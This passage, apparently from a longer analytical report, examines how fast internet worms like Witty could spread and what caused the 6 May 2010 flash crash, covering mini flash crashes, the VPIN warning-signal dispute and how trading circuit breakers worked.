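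Robert Graham of Errata Security (2014) has a simpler explanation. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that read all the traffic to a whole block of addresses, and the US Army ran many of them. A packet sent to any address in the block could infect the sensor, so random scanning would have hit these machines almost at once. Graham also cited the worm's packets as evidence. Witty padded them with leftover data from the infected machine's memory, and later copies carried some of that padding along. A list of a hundred starting machines should have left about a hundred different patterns, but Graham found two. His account is better supported, because the probability calculation assumed that each machine could be reached at only one address. If Graham is right, the attacker did not need to find targets beforehand.

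The number of machines Witty infected is also disputed. In *Witty once more*, a post on F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) suggests that 12,000 is too low, since the worm wrecked many machines before any monitor could detect them. Kumar and colleagues found that a flaw in how Witty chose addresses kept it from ever trying about 10% of them.

### How fast a worm could be

Random scanning wastes almost every packet on addresses with no vulnerable machine. A worm that carried a complete list of vulnerable machines would waste very few. Weaver, Staniford and their colleagues called this a flash worm and estimated its infection time at under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford and colleagues later wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

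"The Top Speed of Flash Worms" (2004) simulated a worm like Slammer that started with a list of one million vulnerable hosts, using measured internet delays and the packet rates of machines infected by the Witty worm. The simulated worm reached 95% of the hosts in 510 milliseconds. A version that first had to open a connection to each target, as Code Red did, took 1.3 seconds. A packet took about 100 milliseconds on average to cross the internet, so the faster worm needed only the time of about five crossings, too little for a person to notice the attack and respond.

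No one had reported a flash worm in the wild when the paper appeared, and the estimate assumes conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker must already have the list, and it must be reasonably accurate. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, points out that the result also depends on finding and using machines with very fast connections, starting with one that can send 750 million bits a second.

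## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, programs with different aims reacted to each other's trades, and no formula as simple as Slammer's S-curve describes it. The records are much better than those for the worms, because the Chicago exchange logged the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade. Researchers therefore agree fairly closely on what happened and when, but still disagree about the cause.

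### Thirteen minutes in the E-mini

The program that began selling E-minis at 2:32 p.m. belonged to Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas. The company wanted to hedge shares it owned by taking a position that would gain if they fell, so it set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Clearfield and Weatherall call the order large but "basically unremarkable", since the firm had made similar trades for decades. But no trader's E-mini position had changed by so much in one day since the start of the year, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the final report by CFTC and SEC staff, published on 30 September 2010.

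The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute. It had no minimum price or minimum completion time. A person with the same order might have slowed down when the price dropped sharply, but the program responded only to volume.

At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and investors who wanted to hold the contracts each bought some of them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis in Chicago and sold either the index's individual shares or SPY in New York. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. These trades carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

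The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:41 p.m. Over the next four and a half minutes the broad market dropped by 5 to 6%, leaving it 9 or 10% below its opening level. The Dow Jones index lost more than 600 points in five minutes, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that defended a trader later charged over the crash. Some accounts put the loss in those few minutes at 1,000 points, but that figure better fits the fall since the morning.

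Near the end of the fall, high-frequency traders were largely trading with one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or more than 1,900 a second, but finished with only about 200 more than they had started with. The whole E-mini market had averaged about 100 contracts a second over the previous three days. Hardly anyone was willing to keep what they bought, and the regulators compared the trading to a game of hot potato.

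By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had some 40,000 to go. At that moment, the exchange's automatic rule paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and climbed, though researchers dispute how much the pause contributed. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop. The program sold its remaining contracts during the recovery, so heavy selling did not keep the price down once buyers had returned.

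### How volume fed the selling

A rule that ties sales to volume can feed on itself, because the program's own sales lead to more trading. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute for unrelated reasons. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands m times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, the total volume for that minute is 10,000 + mS. In the next minute the program therefore sells

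0.09 × (10,000 + mS)

The table gives its sales per minute for three values of m.

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 6 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If every buyer keeps the contract, the feedback is negligible. If each contract changes hands six times, the program's sales roughly double and then level off at just under 2,000 a minute. If each changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), every contract sold generates enough volume to trigger the sale of more than one other, so sales keep growing until the program has sold its full order of 75,000.

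Over the three days before the crash, the E-mini market traded about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish the whole order. The program actually sold 35,000 contracts in about thirteen and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute. If it kept to its 9%, the market must have been trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, five times the usual rate.

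Not all of that extra volume came from the feedback, since the day was already busy and many other people were selling. But Albert Kyle, one of the researchers who worked on the exchange's records, writes in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this sale went much faster than others of similar size. Kyle thinks the hot-potato trading sped it up and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

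### What the fast traders did

To find out how the fast firms had behaved, Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. The market had no official market makers, so they identified intermediaries by how accounts traded on the three days before the crash. An account qualified if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days, if its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and if its holdings stayed close to that position from minute to minute. The researchers labelled the 16 intermediaries with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the others, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". Accounts kept their labels on 6 May even if they behaved differently that day, because relabelling them would have hidden the change the researchers were looking for.

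In the three days before the crash, a small group of High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all trading volume. The researchers measured how this group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, and compared the period of falling prices on 6 May with the earlier days. They found no significant overall change in the group's pattern, although the slower Market Makers did change theirs.

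The fast firms still played a part in the crash. They normally hold very few contracts, which works when a buyer turns up soon after each seller, but on 6 May the sellers kept coming. The fast firms bought during the early minutes of the fall, never holding more than about 4,000 contracts, then aggressively sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, while the price was dropping further. In Kyle's summary, their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, but their early buying softened the fall and their later selling made it worse.

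The fast group's market timing probably mattered too. On the days before the crash, these firms made 34% of all aggressive sales, meaning sales to buyers whose orders were already waiting. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts traded before the price ticked down, but only 15% for the first 100 at the new price. The pattern was similar on 6 May, so these firms often used up the last of the waiting buy orders at each price.

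While the price was falling, investors reducing their exposure sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought, and other traders had to buy the difference. Intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Most of the rest went to a group classified in the study as opportunistic traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares in New York at the same time.

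The records contain only completed trades, so they don't show whether a firm withdrew its offers to buy before anyone accepted them. The finding that fast traders behaved as usual therefore covers only what they bought and sold, not whether they helped to empty the order book.

### Shares at one cent

A second crisis hit individual shares while the futures were recovering. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

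Many of the sales at absurd prices began as stop-loss orders, which private investors place to limit their losses. A stop-loss order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a preset level, and in its common form it accepts whatever price is available. On 6 May that was sometimes a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Dealers posted these to meet a formal duty to quote a price at all times, and they never expected anyone to accept. US share markets thus placed obligations on dealers that the E-mini market did not, but dealers could meet them without providing any useful liquidity.

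Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which undid some of the damage. They could do so only because they had a complete record and the authority to reverse trades. The 60% cutoff was blunt, since someone who had sold at 50% below the earlier price did not get the shares back.

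Exchange-traded funds, which include SPY, had a disproportionate share of the cancellations. Madhavan (2012) found in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that fragmentation, the spread of trading over many separate venues, helps to explain which securities had extreme price moves. A sell order may reach a venue with no buyers even if some are waiting at another.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

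The regulators' 2010 report did not mention manipulation as a cause. In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, is the most detailed public test of the accusation. Citing the criminal complaint, they report that his program typically added 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels, from the fourth to the seventh in the order book. Those orders were too far from the current price to trade immediately, but other firms could see them and might lower their own prices in response.

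The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's program maintained sell orders worth $170 million to more than $200 million. At that day's prices, that is between 3,000 and 4,000 contracts. For a time, these orders made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders and nearly equalled all waiting buy orders.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He was the second person convicted of criminally spoofing US futures markets, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. The original 22 counts had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked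 for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's plea established that he spoofed the market, but not how far his orders moved the price on the day of the crash. An expert witness for the government had argued that large imbalances deep in the order book affect later prices. To check this, Aldrich and colleagues obtained the E-mini order book for ten price levels on each side, with every change recorded to the millisecond. In the half hour before the crash, the book held far more orders to sell than to buy, with the excess at the deeper levels, much as the complaint against Sarao would suggest. But the book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

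They then used data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011 to measure how an imbalance in one five-second period related to the price change in the next. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. On the E-mini, that is less than a hundredth of the smallest possible price step. By comparison, the market lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 6 May, which suggests that the crash produced the correlation. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result.

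The size of the effect is convincing as an average, but the same number of orders could matter more in a crash, when the book is nearly empty. The main test also looks only five seconds ahead, while Sarao's program ran for long periods. A second test, though, followed the effect for about two minutes and again found very little. Aldrich and colleagues admit that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were looking for imbalances deep in the book and that this signal drove other traders out of the market.

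### Broken arbitrage and late prices

Arbitrage normally keeps E-mini and SPY prices aligned, since both follow the same index. If a large sale pushes the E-mini down, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY until the gap closes, so the seller in Chicago in effect has access to buyers in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this link broke during the crash and left the seller with only the buyers in Chicago. They used Waddell & Reed's own trading data and describe their evidence as suggestive. Yueshen argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that cross-market arbitrage deserves closer monitoring.

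By their estimate, the link between E-mini and SPY prices failed at about 2:44:27, a minute before the low, and did not recover until after 2:53. Aldrich and colleagues found the data connection was working up to the pause. SPY orders on Nasdaq still shifted within 7 or 8 milliseconds of each E-mini move in Chicago. Firms in New York could evidently see the E-mini price, so something else must have stopped them from closing the gap.

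One plausible reason is that the arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. An arbitrageur who keeps buying E-minis and selling SPY in a market that moves only one way builds up a large position in each, even if every pair of trades is profitable on paper. The firms that guarantee a trader's deals limit the size of these positions, and Aldrich and colleagues suspect that too few traders had the capacity left to continue. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, SPY traded at a premium over the E-mini that reached five index points or more. At $50 a point, a five-point premium offered a potential profit of $250 per contract, which arbitrageurs would normally have competed away within milliseconds.

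Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the price data. About 18% of that day's SPY volume was traded off the exchanges, and at 2:42:45 some of those trades began to reach the public price feed late. The delay grew to 90 seconds, at which point the rules required late trades to be labelled as out of sequence. Until the labels appeared at 2:46:18, the feed jumped back and forth between current and old prices. Reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents within 878 quarter-second intervals on 6 May. None of the other days they checked had more than one such interval.

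A trading program that received such prices might reasonably have stopped trading until they made sense again. The delays may instead have been only a symptom of the rush. Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open, and answering it would require knowing which firms relied on that feed.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

The timing suggests that neither the late reports nor the arbitrage failure started the crash. The steep fall was under way by about 2:42, before the late reports appeared and more than two minutes before arbitrage failed. Either could have deepened the crash, and the arbitrage failure probably did, because it cut the seller off from New York just as buying interest in Chicago was running out.

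The regulators' explanation, a very large seller in an already thin market, fits the evidence better than the others. The program sold 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, about the amount by which investors' sales exceeded their purchases. Sarao's orders were about a tenth of that size, and he did not mean them to trade. However, Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the program's orders waited for a buyer, so the program pushed the price down less directly than the total suggests. The data company Nanex has argued that none of the program's orders sold directly to waiting buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen's finding contradicts this.

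The state of the market probably mattered as much as the seller. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, a day with similar stress and even more message traffic, on which trading stayed orderly. In their simple simulation, two fast traders follow any run of price moves and a third participant represents all other traders. When these other traders accounted for 80% of the activity, none of 100 runs ended in a crash, but at 50%, 53 did. Adding a seller like Waddell & Reed raised those numbers to 2 and 68, a much smaller change than when ordinary traders left. The simulation can only show that such a mechanism could work, because the researchers programmed the fast traders to chase prices. But Kirilenko and colleagues did find real fast traders selling just before prices fell.

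In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, drew a similar conclusion from the staff report, writing that "there was no one culprit". If the market was that fragile, some other large order might have set off a crash that afternoon or on another day. Aldrich and colleagues therefore worried about the Sarao prosecution, though they did not dispute that he had broken the law. If regulators believed spoofing had caused the crash, they might treat convictions as a substitute for changing how the markets worked.

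## Mini flash crashes and the search for warning signs

The 2010 crash is a single case, so researchers have looked for smaller, similar events that they can count. A flash event is a large price move that mostly reverses within minutes, without news to explain it. A mini flash crash is a flash event in a single share, and it is often over in about a second. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 and found 18,520 events that they took to be mini flash crashes. If such events became more common before a large crash, they might serve as a warning.

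### What Johnson and colleagues counted

The definition came from the data company Nanex, where one of the co-authors worked. To count as a crash, a share's price had to tick down at least ten times before ticking up and fall by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. Upward spikes had to meet the same criteria in the opposite direction. The definition doesn't require the price to return to its earlier level, so the total probably includes many moves that were not flash events in the strict sense.

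Johnson and colleagues found about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000. The distribution of sizes also changed with duration. Price moves over longer periods roughly follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a move divides its frequency by a constant factor. Events longer than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down as the researchers included shorter ones, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Both thresholds are close to the limits of human reaction, and the researchers concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below them.

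Their explanation is a model in which N traders each pick a strategy based on the last m price moves. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders then use the same strategy and buy or sell together. This makes price swings grow in proportion to N, so a hundred times as many traders make the swings a hundred times as large. If strategies were plentiful, the swings would grow with the square root of N and become only ten times as large.

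The model fits the pattern, but the researchers did not know who had made the trades, and they accept that other explanations are possible. A single large order running through a thin order book would also be over in a fraction of a second, without any programs reacting to each other.

They also suggested a link to the financial crisis of 2008. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and they compared the events to tiny cracks in a plane's fuselage before a piece breaks off. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), kept the idea that faster trading creates a new kind of behaviour. The link to the crisis is weak evidence that the events were a warning. Bank shares were very volatile in 2008, which made the fixed threshold of 0.8% easier to cross. The timing also weakens the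 case, because Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 and the number of events rose from 1,058 that month to 2,919 in October.

### One order at one exchange

Those monthly counts come from *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012), which examined 5,140 events from four volatile months using the same definition. The paper attributes the crashes to US market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. The rules stop an exchange from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but they protect only the best price in each exchange's order book. A trader can also use an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best-priced orders at every exchange simultaneously and lets one exchange fill the rest immediately.

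Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $20.00, and its next buyers offer $19.80. Exchange B also has buyers for 100 shares at $20.00, and buyers for thousands more at $19.99. A trader sweeping 1,000 shares through A sells 100 at B and 100 at A for $20.00, then sells the other 800 at A for $19.80 or less. The price at A drops by at least 1%, even though B had enough buyers at $19.99 for all 800 shares.

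Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the events to sweep orders. Another 5% came from a similar process in which the exchange passed on part of the order, and they could not classify the remaining 28%. Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in these events, compared with 32% of trading volume on the day of the flash crash, so how common they are does not fully explain their role. The classification explains how prices fell but not why anyone sent the orders. The researchers suspect high-frequency traders mainly because the events were so fast and ordinary investors can't send sweep orders.

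Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a market rule was responsible, since upward spikes were about as frequent as crashes. That is a good argument against a rule that affects only falling prices, but not against sweep orders, which can run through waiting sell orders as easily as waiting buy orders.

More recent data also point to thin order books. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the Nanex definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces people who bet against a share to buy it. Most events happened just after the market opened or after it closed, when fewer orders are waiting. The larger jumps tended to involve less trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before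 an event. In most cases the price did not bounce back at once.

### Fast traders in one share and in many

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that fast traders usually supply liquidity when one stock moves sharply, but on balance consume it when several do. They used Nasdaq's records of 26 fast trading firms in 40 large stocks during 2008 and 2009, split the time into ten-second intervals, and selected the 0.1% with the most extreme price changes, about 45,200 in all. An earlier version of the paper forms a chapter of Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

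In an average extreme move, the firms traded 2,296 shares in its direction by taking other people's waiting orders and 2,539 shares against it through their own waiting orders, a net of only 243 shares against the move. When one stock moved alone, they traded a net 1,296 shares against the move, but when two or more stocks moved within the same ten seconds, they added to the moves by trading a net 549 shares per stock in the same direction. The researchers think risk limits explain the switch, since a firm caught in many falling stocks at once can lose much more.

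Firms with a formal commitment to supply liquidity behave similarly. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied 37 French shares in 2013. These firms bought when one share fell sharply but sold when several fell together, leaving slower traders to do the buying. The exchange charged the firms lower fees for keeping offers in the market but gave them no extra reward for doing so in a crisis.

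The finding for single shares is less secure. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, replaced the fixed ten-second intervals with the exact start and end of each shock. They found no sign that fast traders triggered the shocks, but they did find that fast traders made them worse. The UK regulator, the FCA, found that most of the firms driving extreme moves in UK shares in 2014 and 2015 were firms that trade on behalf of clients.

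Firms that soften a fall in one share may deepen a fall across the market. If so, mini flash crashes are harder to use as a warning, because a market can absorb thousands of small events without anyone learning how it would cope with a large one.

### Fifteen a day

Johnson and colleagues described their 18,520 events as "more than one per trading day", but the period had about 1,270 trading days, so the average was about 15 a day. Someone who treated each event as an alarm would have had more than 18,000 alarms for the one market-wide flash crash in that time.

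Treating only unusually busy periods as warnings would still produce false alarms. October 2008 had about 127 mini flash crashes per trading day but no market-wide flash crash. May 2010 had about 25 per day, including any on the day of the market-wide crash. An alarm sensitive enough to go off in May 2010 would also have gone off throughout the autumn of 2008.

The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a rare event. Suppose that a crash happens on one day in 1,270, that a signal always appears beforehand, and that it also appears on a fraction f of ordinary days. The chance that a crash follows the signal is then

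1 / (1 + 1,269f)

If the signal appears on 10% of ordinary days, the chance that it is right when it appears is one in 128. At 1%, the chance is about one in 14. Even at 0.1%, the signal would be wrong more often than right.

### The dispute over VPIN

The best-known attempt at a better signal is VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", which measures how one-sided trading is. If nearly everyone is selling, they may know something that the market makers buying from them don't, and market makers who fear this may stop buying. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* that VPIN captured this growing danger in the hours and days before the 2010 crash.

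To calculate VPIN, analysts divide trading into buckets of equal volume, about 40,000 contracts each for the E-mini. For each bucket, they estimate how many contracts buyers and sellers each initiated and divide the difference by the bucket size. If buyers initiated 25,000 contracts and sellers 15,000, the ratio is 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. VPIN is the average of this ratio over recent buckets.

Easley and colleagues said that VPIN was in the top 10% of its past readings by 11:55 a.m. on the day of the crash and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. They said it had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30, two minutes before the large selling program began.

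In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011, last revised 2013), Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from E-mini trades since January 2008 and could not confirm that it hit a record high before the crash. It rose that day from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just beforehand. But it had passed that level on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and it reached its all-time high only after the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko also argued that VPIN mostly measures how busy the market is. The original version labelled all of a minute's trades as buying if the price rose and selling if it fell. At the E-mini's usual pace of about 5,900 contracts a minute, a bucket takes about seven minutes to fill, and the rising and falling minutes partly cancel out. At 20,000 a minute, it takes about two minutes. If a coin toss decided each minute's label, the average ratio would be 0.31 for a seven-minute bucket and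 0.50 for a two-minute one. VPIN would therefore rise sharply in heavy trading even if the labels carried no information about who was buying or selling. They ran a test with random labels and found that trading activity explained almost all the systematic variation in VPIN.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied to their critics in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012), which has the same main title as the critics' paper. They accused the critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". They had meanwhile developed a version of VPIN that splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), they called VPIN a useful indicator of short-term volatility, which is a weaker claim than saying it gives hours of warning before a crash. They also maintained that VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more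 than an hour before the Flash Crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, answered both points. In their data, the original version stayed above only its 95.3% level during the hour before the crash, and it had matched or exceeded that on 39 earlier days. The newer version was even less unusual, because it had passed its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. It also uses price changes to predict price changes, and volatile periods tend to persist anyway. At 2 p.m., the newer VPIN was at about its 80% level, while a standard index of expected volatility, divided by its average over the past month, was close to its 99% level.

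The critics have the better case on the 2010 crash, since whether VPIN set a record can be checked against the data. But the measure still carries some information. *Are high frequency traders responsible for extreme price movements?* reports that VPIN in Nasdaq shares rises quickly before a price jump but peaks only afterwards. Such a rise is easy to recognise on a chart after the jump, but an observer in real time would have to distinguish it from all the rises that no jump followed.

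### What would count as a usable warning

A usable precursor must be computed only from data available at the time and must cross a preset threshold early enough for people to act. It must also improve on simpler signals. A research group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried 16,000 configurations of VPIN and reported a false-alarm rate of about 7%, but they counted an alarm as correct whenever volatility afterwards was above average. Andersen and Bondarenko tried the same kind of test on the S&P 500 using plain recent volatility, without any tuning, and got no false alarms above the 95% level.

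The choice of score matters especially when failures are rare. A forecaster who never predicts a crash is right on 1,269 days out of 1,270. *Machine Learning Predictors of Extreme Events Occurring in Complex Dynamical Systems* (Guth and Sapsis, 2019) therefore compares total error with measures such as balanced error, which gives missed events and false alarms equal weight however rare the events are. Even a good score must be based on several crashes, because one is too few to estimate how often a signal would miss the next.

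How many false alarms people can accept depends on what they do in response. Easley and colleagues gave the example of a rule that would briefly halt trading whenever VPIN passed its 90% level. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, the newer version of VPIN passed that level on 16% of days. Short pauses might be bearable at that rate, but selling a pension fund's shares that often would not be. Installing the Slammer patch was worthwhile whether or not a worm came, but neither mini flash crashes nor the 2002 forecast of very fast worms points to a similar precaution.

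A market warning can also change what it is meant to predict. Easley and colleagues proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN so that market makers could monitor and manage their risk and stay in the market. If those firms instead withdrew their offers when the reading was high, the warning could help cause the shortage of buyers it warned of.

Flora and Reno (2025), in *V-shapes*, detected flash crashes by looking for short, V-shaped price reversals, and found that they have become more frequent over the past decade. The crashes are more likely after periods when volume is high, algorithmic trading is heavy, volatility is low and individual trades move the price more than usual. Volume was also high in the last hours before the 2010 crash, but volatility was already well above normal. A warning system trained on the many small crashes to look for low volatility could therefore have missed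 the large one.

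## How trading halts work and what they achieve

A circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that automatically halts or slows trading when a price moves too far. It operates during the reaction window, after the damage has begun, so nobody needs to have predicted the crash or to know yet why the price is falling.

### The market-wide halt and why it did not fire in 2010

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), which President Reagan commissioned to explain the crash, put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions automatically sell shares or index futures as prices fall, to limit their losses. On the day of the crash, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and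 three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures. They had counted on finding buyers, but the report called this an "illusion of liquidity" that could not survive everyone selling at once.

The next day the markets came close to an unplanned shutdown. By midday trading had stopped in many shares, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). Rumours spread that some of the clearing houses that guarantee trades had failed. The task force thought a halt planned in advance was far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also argued that shares, options and index futures were economically one market, so a halt had to cover all of them.

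The rule of October 1988 stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Because the thresholds were in points, they became smaller percentages of the Dow as share prices rose. A fall of 250 points was 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, and the first halt came on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 4.54%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Traders told the SEC that the market had been orderly, and most firms waited out the 30-minute halt. From April 1998 the thresholds were percentages instead of points, set at 10, 20 and 30%.

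On 6 May 2010 the Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, the SEC chairman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Schapiro, 2010). This was just short of the 10% threshold for a trading halt, which the exchanges fixed in points at the start of each quarter. A 10% fall at that time would not have halted trading anyway, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large selling program started. After 2:30, only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt, and it would have closed the market for the day.

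The rule also set long halts. A 10% fall earlier in the afternoon would have stopped trading for 30 minutes or an hour, longer than the whole flash crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) explained that the halts were this long partly because of the time the New York Stock Exchange had once needed to reopen. The report suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes.

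### Stop Logic, step by step

The halt that did take effect on 6 May came from the Chicago exchange's Stop Logic, which guards against chains of stop-loss orders, a narrower problem than a market crash. When few buyers are waiting, one stop-loss order can push the price down far enough to activate the next. Stop Logic pauses trading in the E-mini if such a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points (24 ticks).

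*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given on behalf of CME Group, which owns the exchange, describes the sequence that led to the halt. At 2:45:27 p.m. the E-mini was trading just under 1,070. Several sellers took it down to 1,062, where a stop order to sell 150 contracts became active and pushed it to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took it down to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took the price to 1,056. That was exactly 6 points below 1,062, and more stop orders were waiting there. At 2:45:28 the matching engine stopped matching orders.

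The price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which had been one tick for most of that hour, was 26 ticks for less than a millisecond.

For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. They could not enter market orders, which accept any price, so every new seller had to name a minimum. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that trading then restarted with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day.

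An auction pools all the orders and sets the price at which the most contracts can trade. Suppose that during the pause buyers bid for 300 contracts at up to 1,057.50, 400 at up to 1,056.75 and 500 at up to 1,056.00. Sellers offer 250 at 1,055.00 or more, 450 at 1,056.75 or more and 600 at 1,058.00 or more. Only 250 contracts could trade at 1,056.00, because the other sellers want more, and only 300 could trade at 1,057.50. At 1,056.75, buyers would take 700 contracts and sellers would supply 700, so all 700 trade at that price. In continuous trading, a seller who arrived a moment before those buyers might have sold at a much lower price.

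The real auction also produced 1,056.75. Within three minutes the E-mini had risen to 1,097.

### Did the pause end the crash?

CME Group (2010), the exchange's operator, said that the pause let traders supply the liquidity that led to the rally. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, which did not run an exchange, agreed that the pause had "worked effectively". Duffy also pointed to shares that kept falling in New York, where no such rule applied. Procter & Gamble did not reach its low until 2:47:15, nearly two minutes after the futures. His example of 3M is weaker because it reached its low only 19 seconds after the futures.

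Aldrich and colleagues proposed a rival explanation based on the late-reported SPY trades. They observed that the market kept drifting down for about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened, then turned up at about the time the stream of delayed prices also paused. If trading programs had withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, this second pause might have brought them back. The Chicago halt would then have helped only indirectly, perhaps by causing the firms that were reporting late to stop trading. Aldrich and colleagues call these observations "preliminary and tenuous".

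Two details support the exchange's account. Duffy gives 1,056.00 as the E-mini's low for that hour, and trading resumed at 1,056.75, so the futures fell by at most three ticks after the pause, compared with 51 in the half second before it. The official labels marking late trades as out of sequence did not appear until 2:46:18, about half a minute after the market had turned, so they cannot have started the recovery. A gap in the delayed prices might have started it, but nobody has shown that the fast firms relied on that feed.

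The pause almost certainly broke the chain of stop orders, since it halted all trading when more of those orders were about to become active. It is less certain that the pause also caused the rally. Buyers may have been ready to return at that price anyway, and the link between Chicago and New York prices stayed broken for several more minutes.

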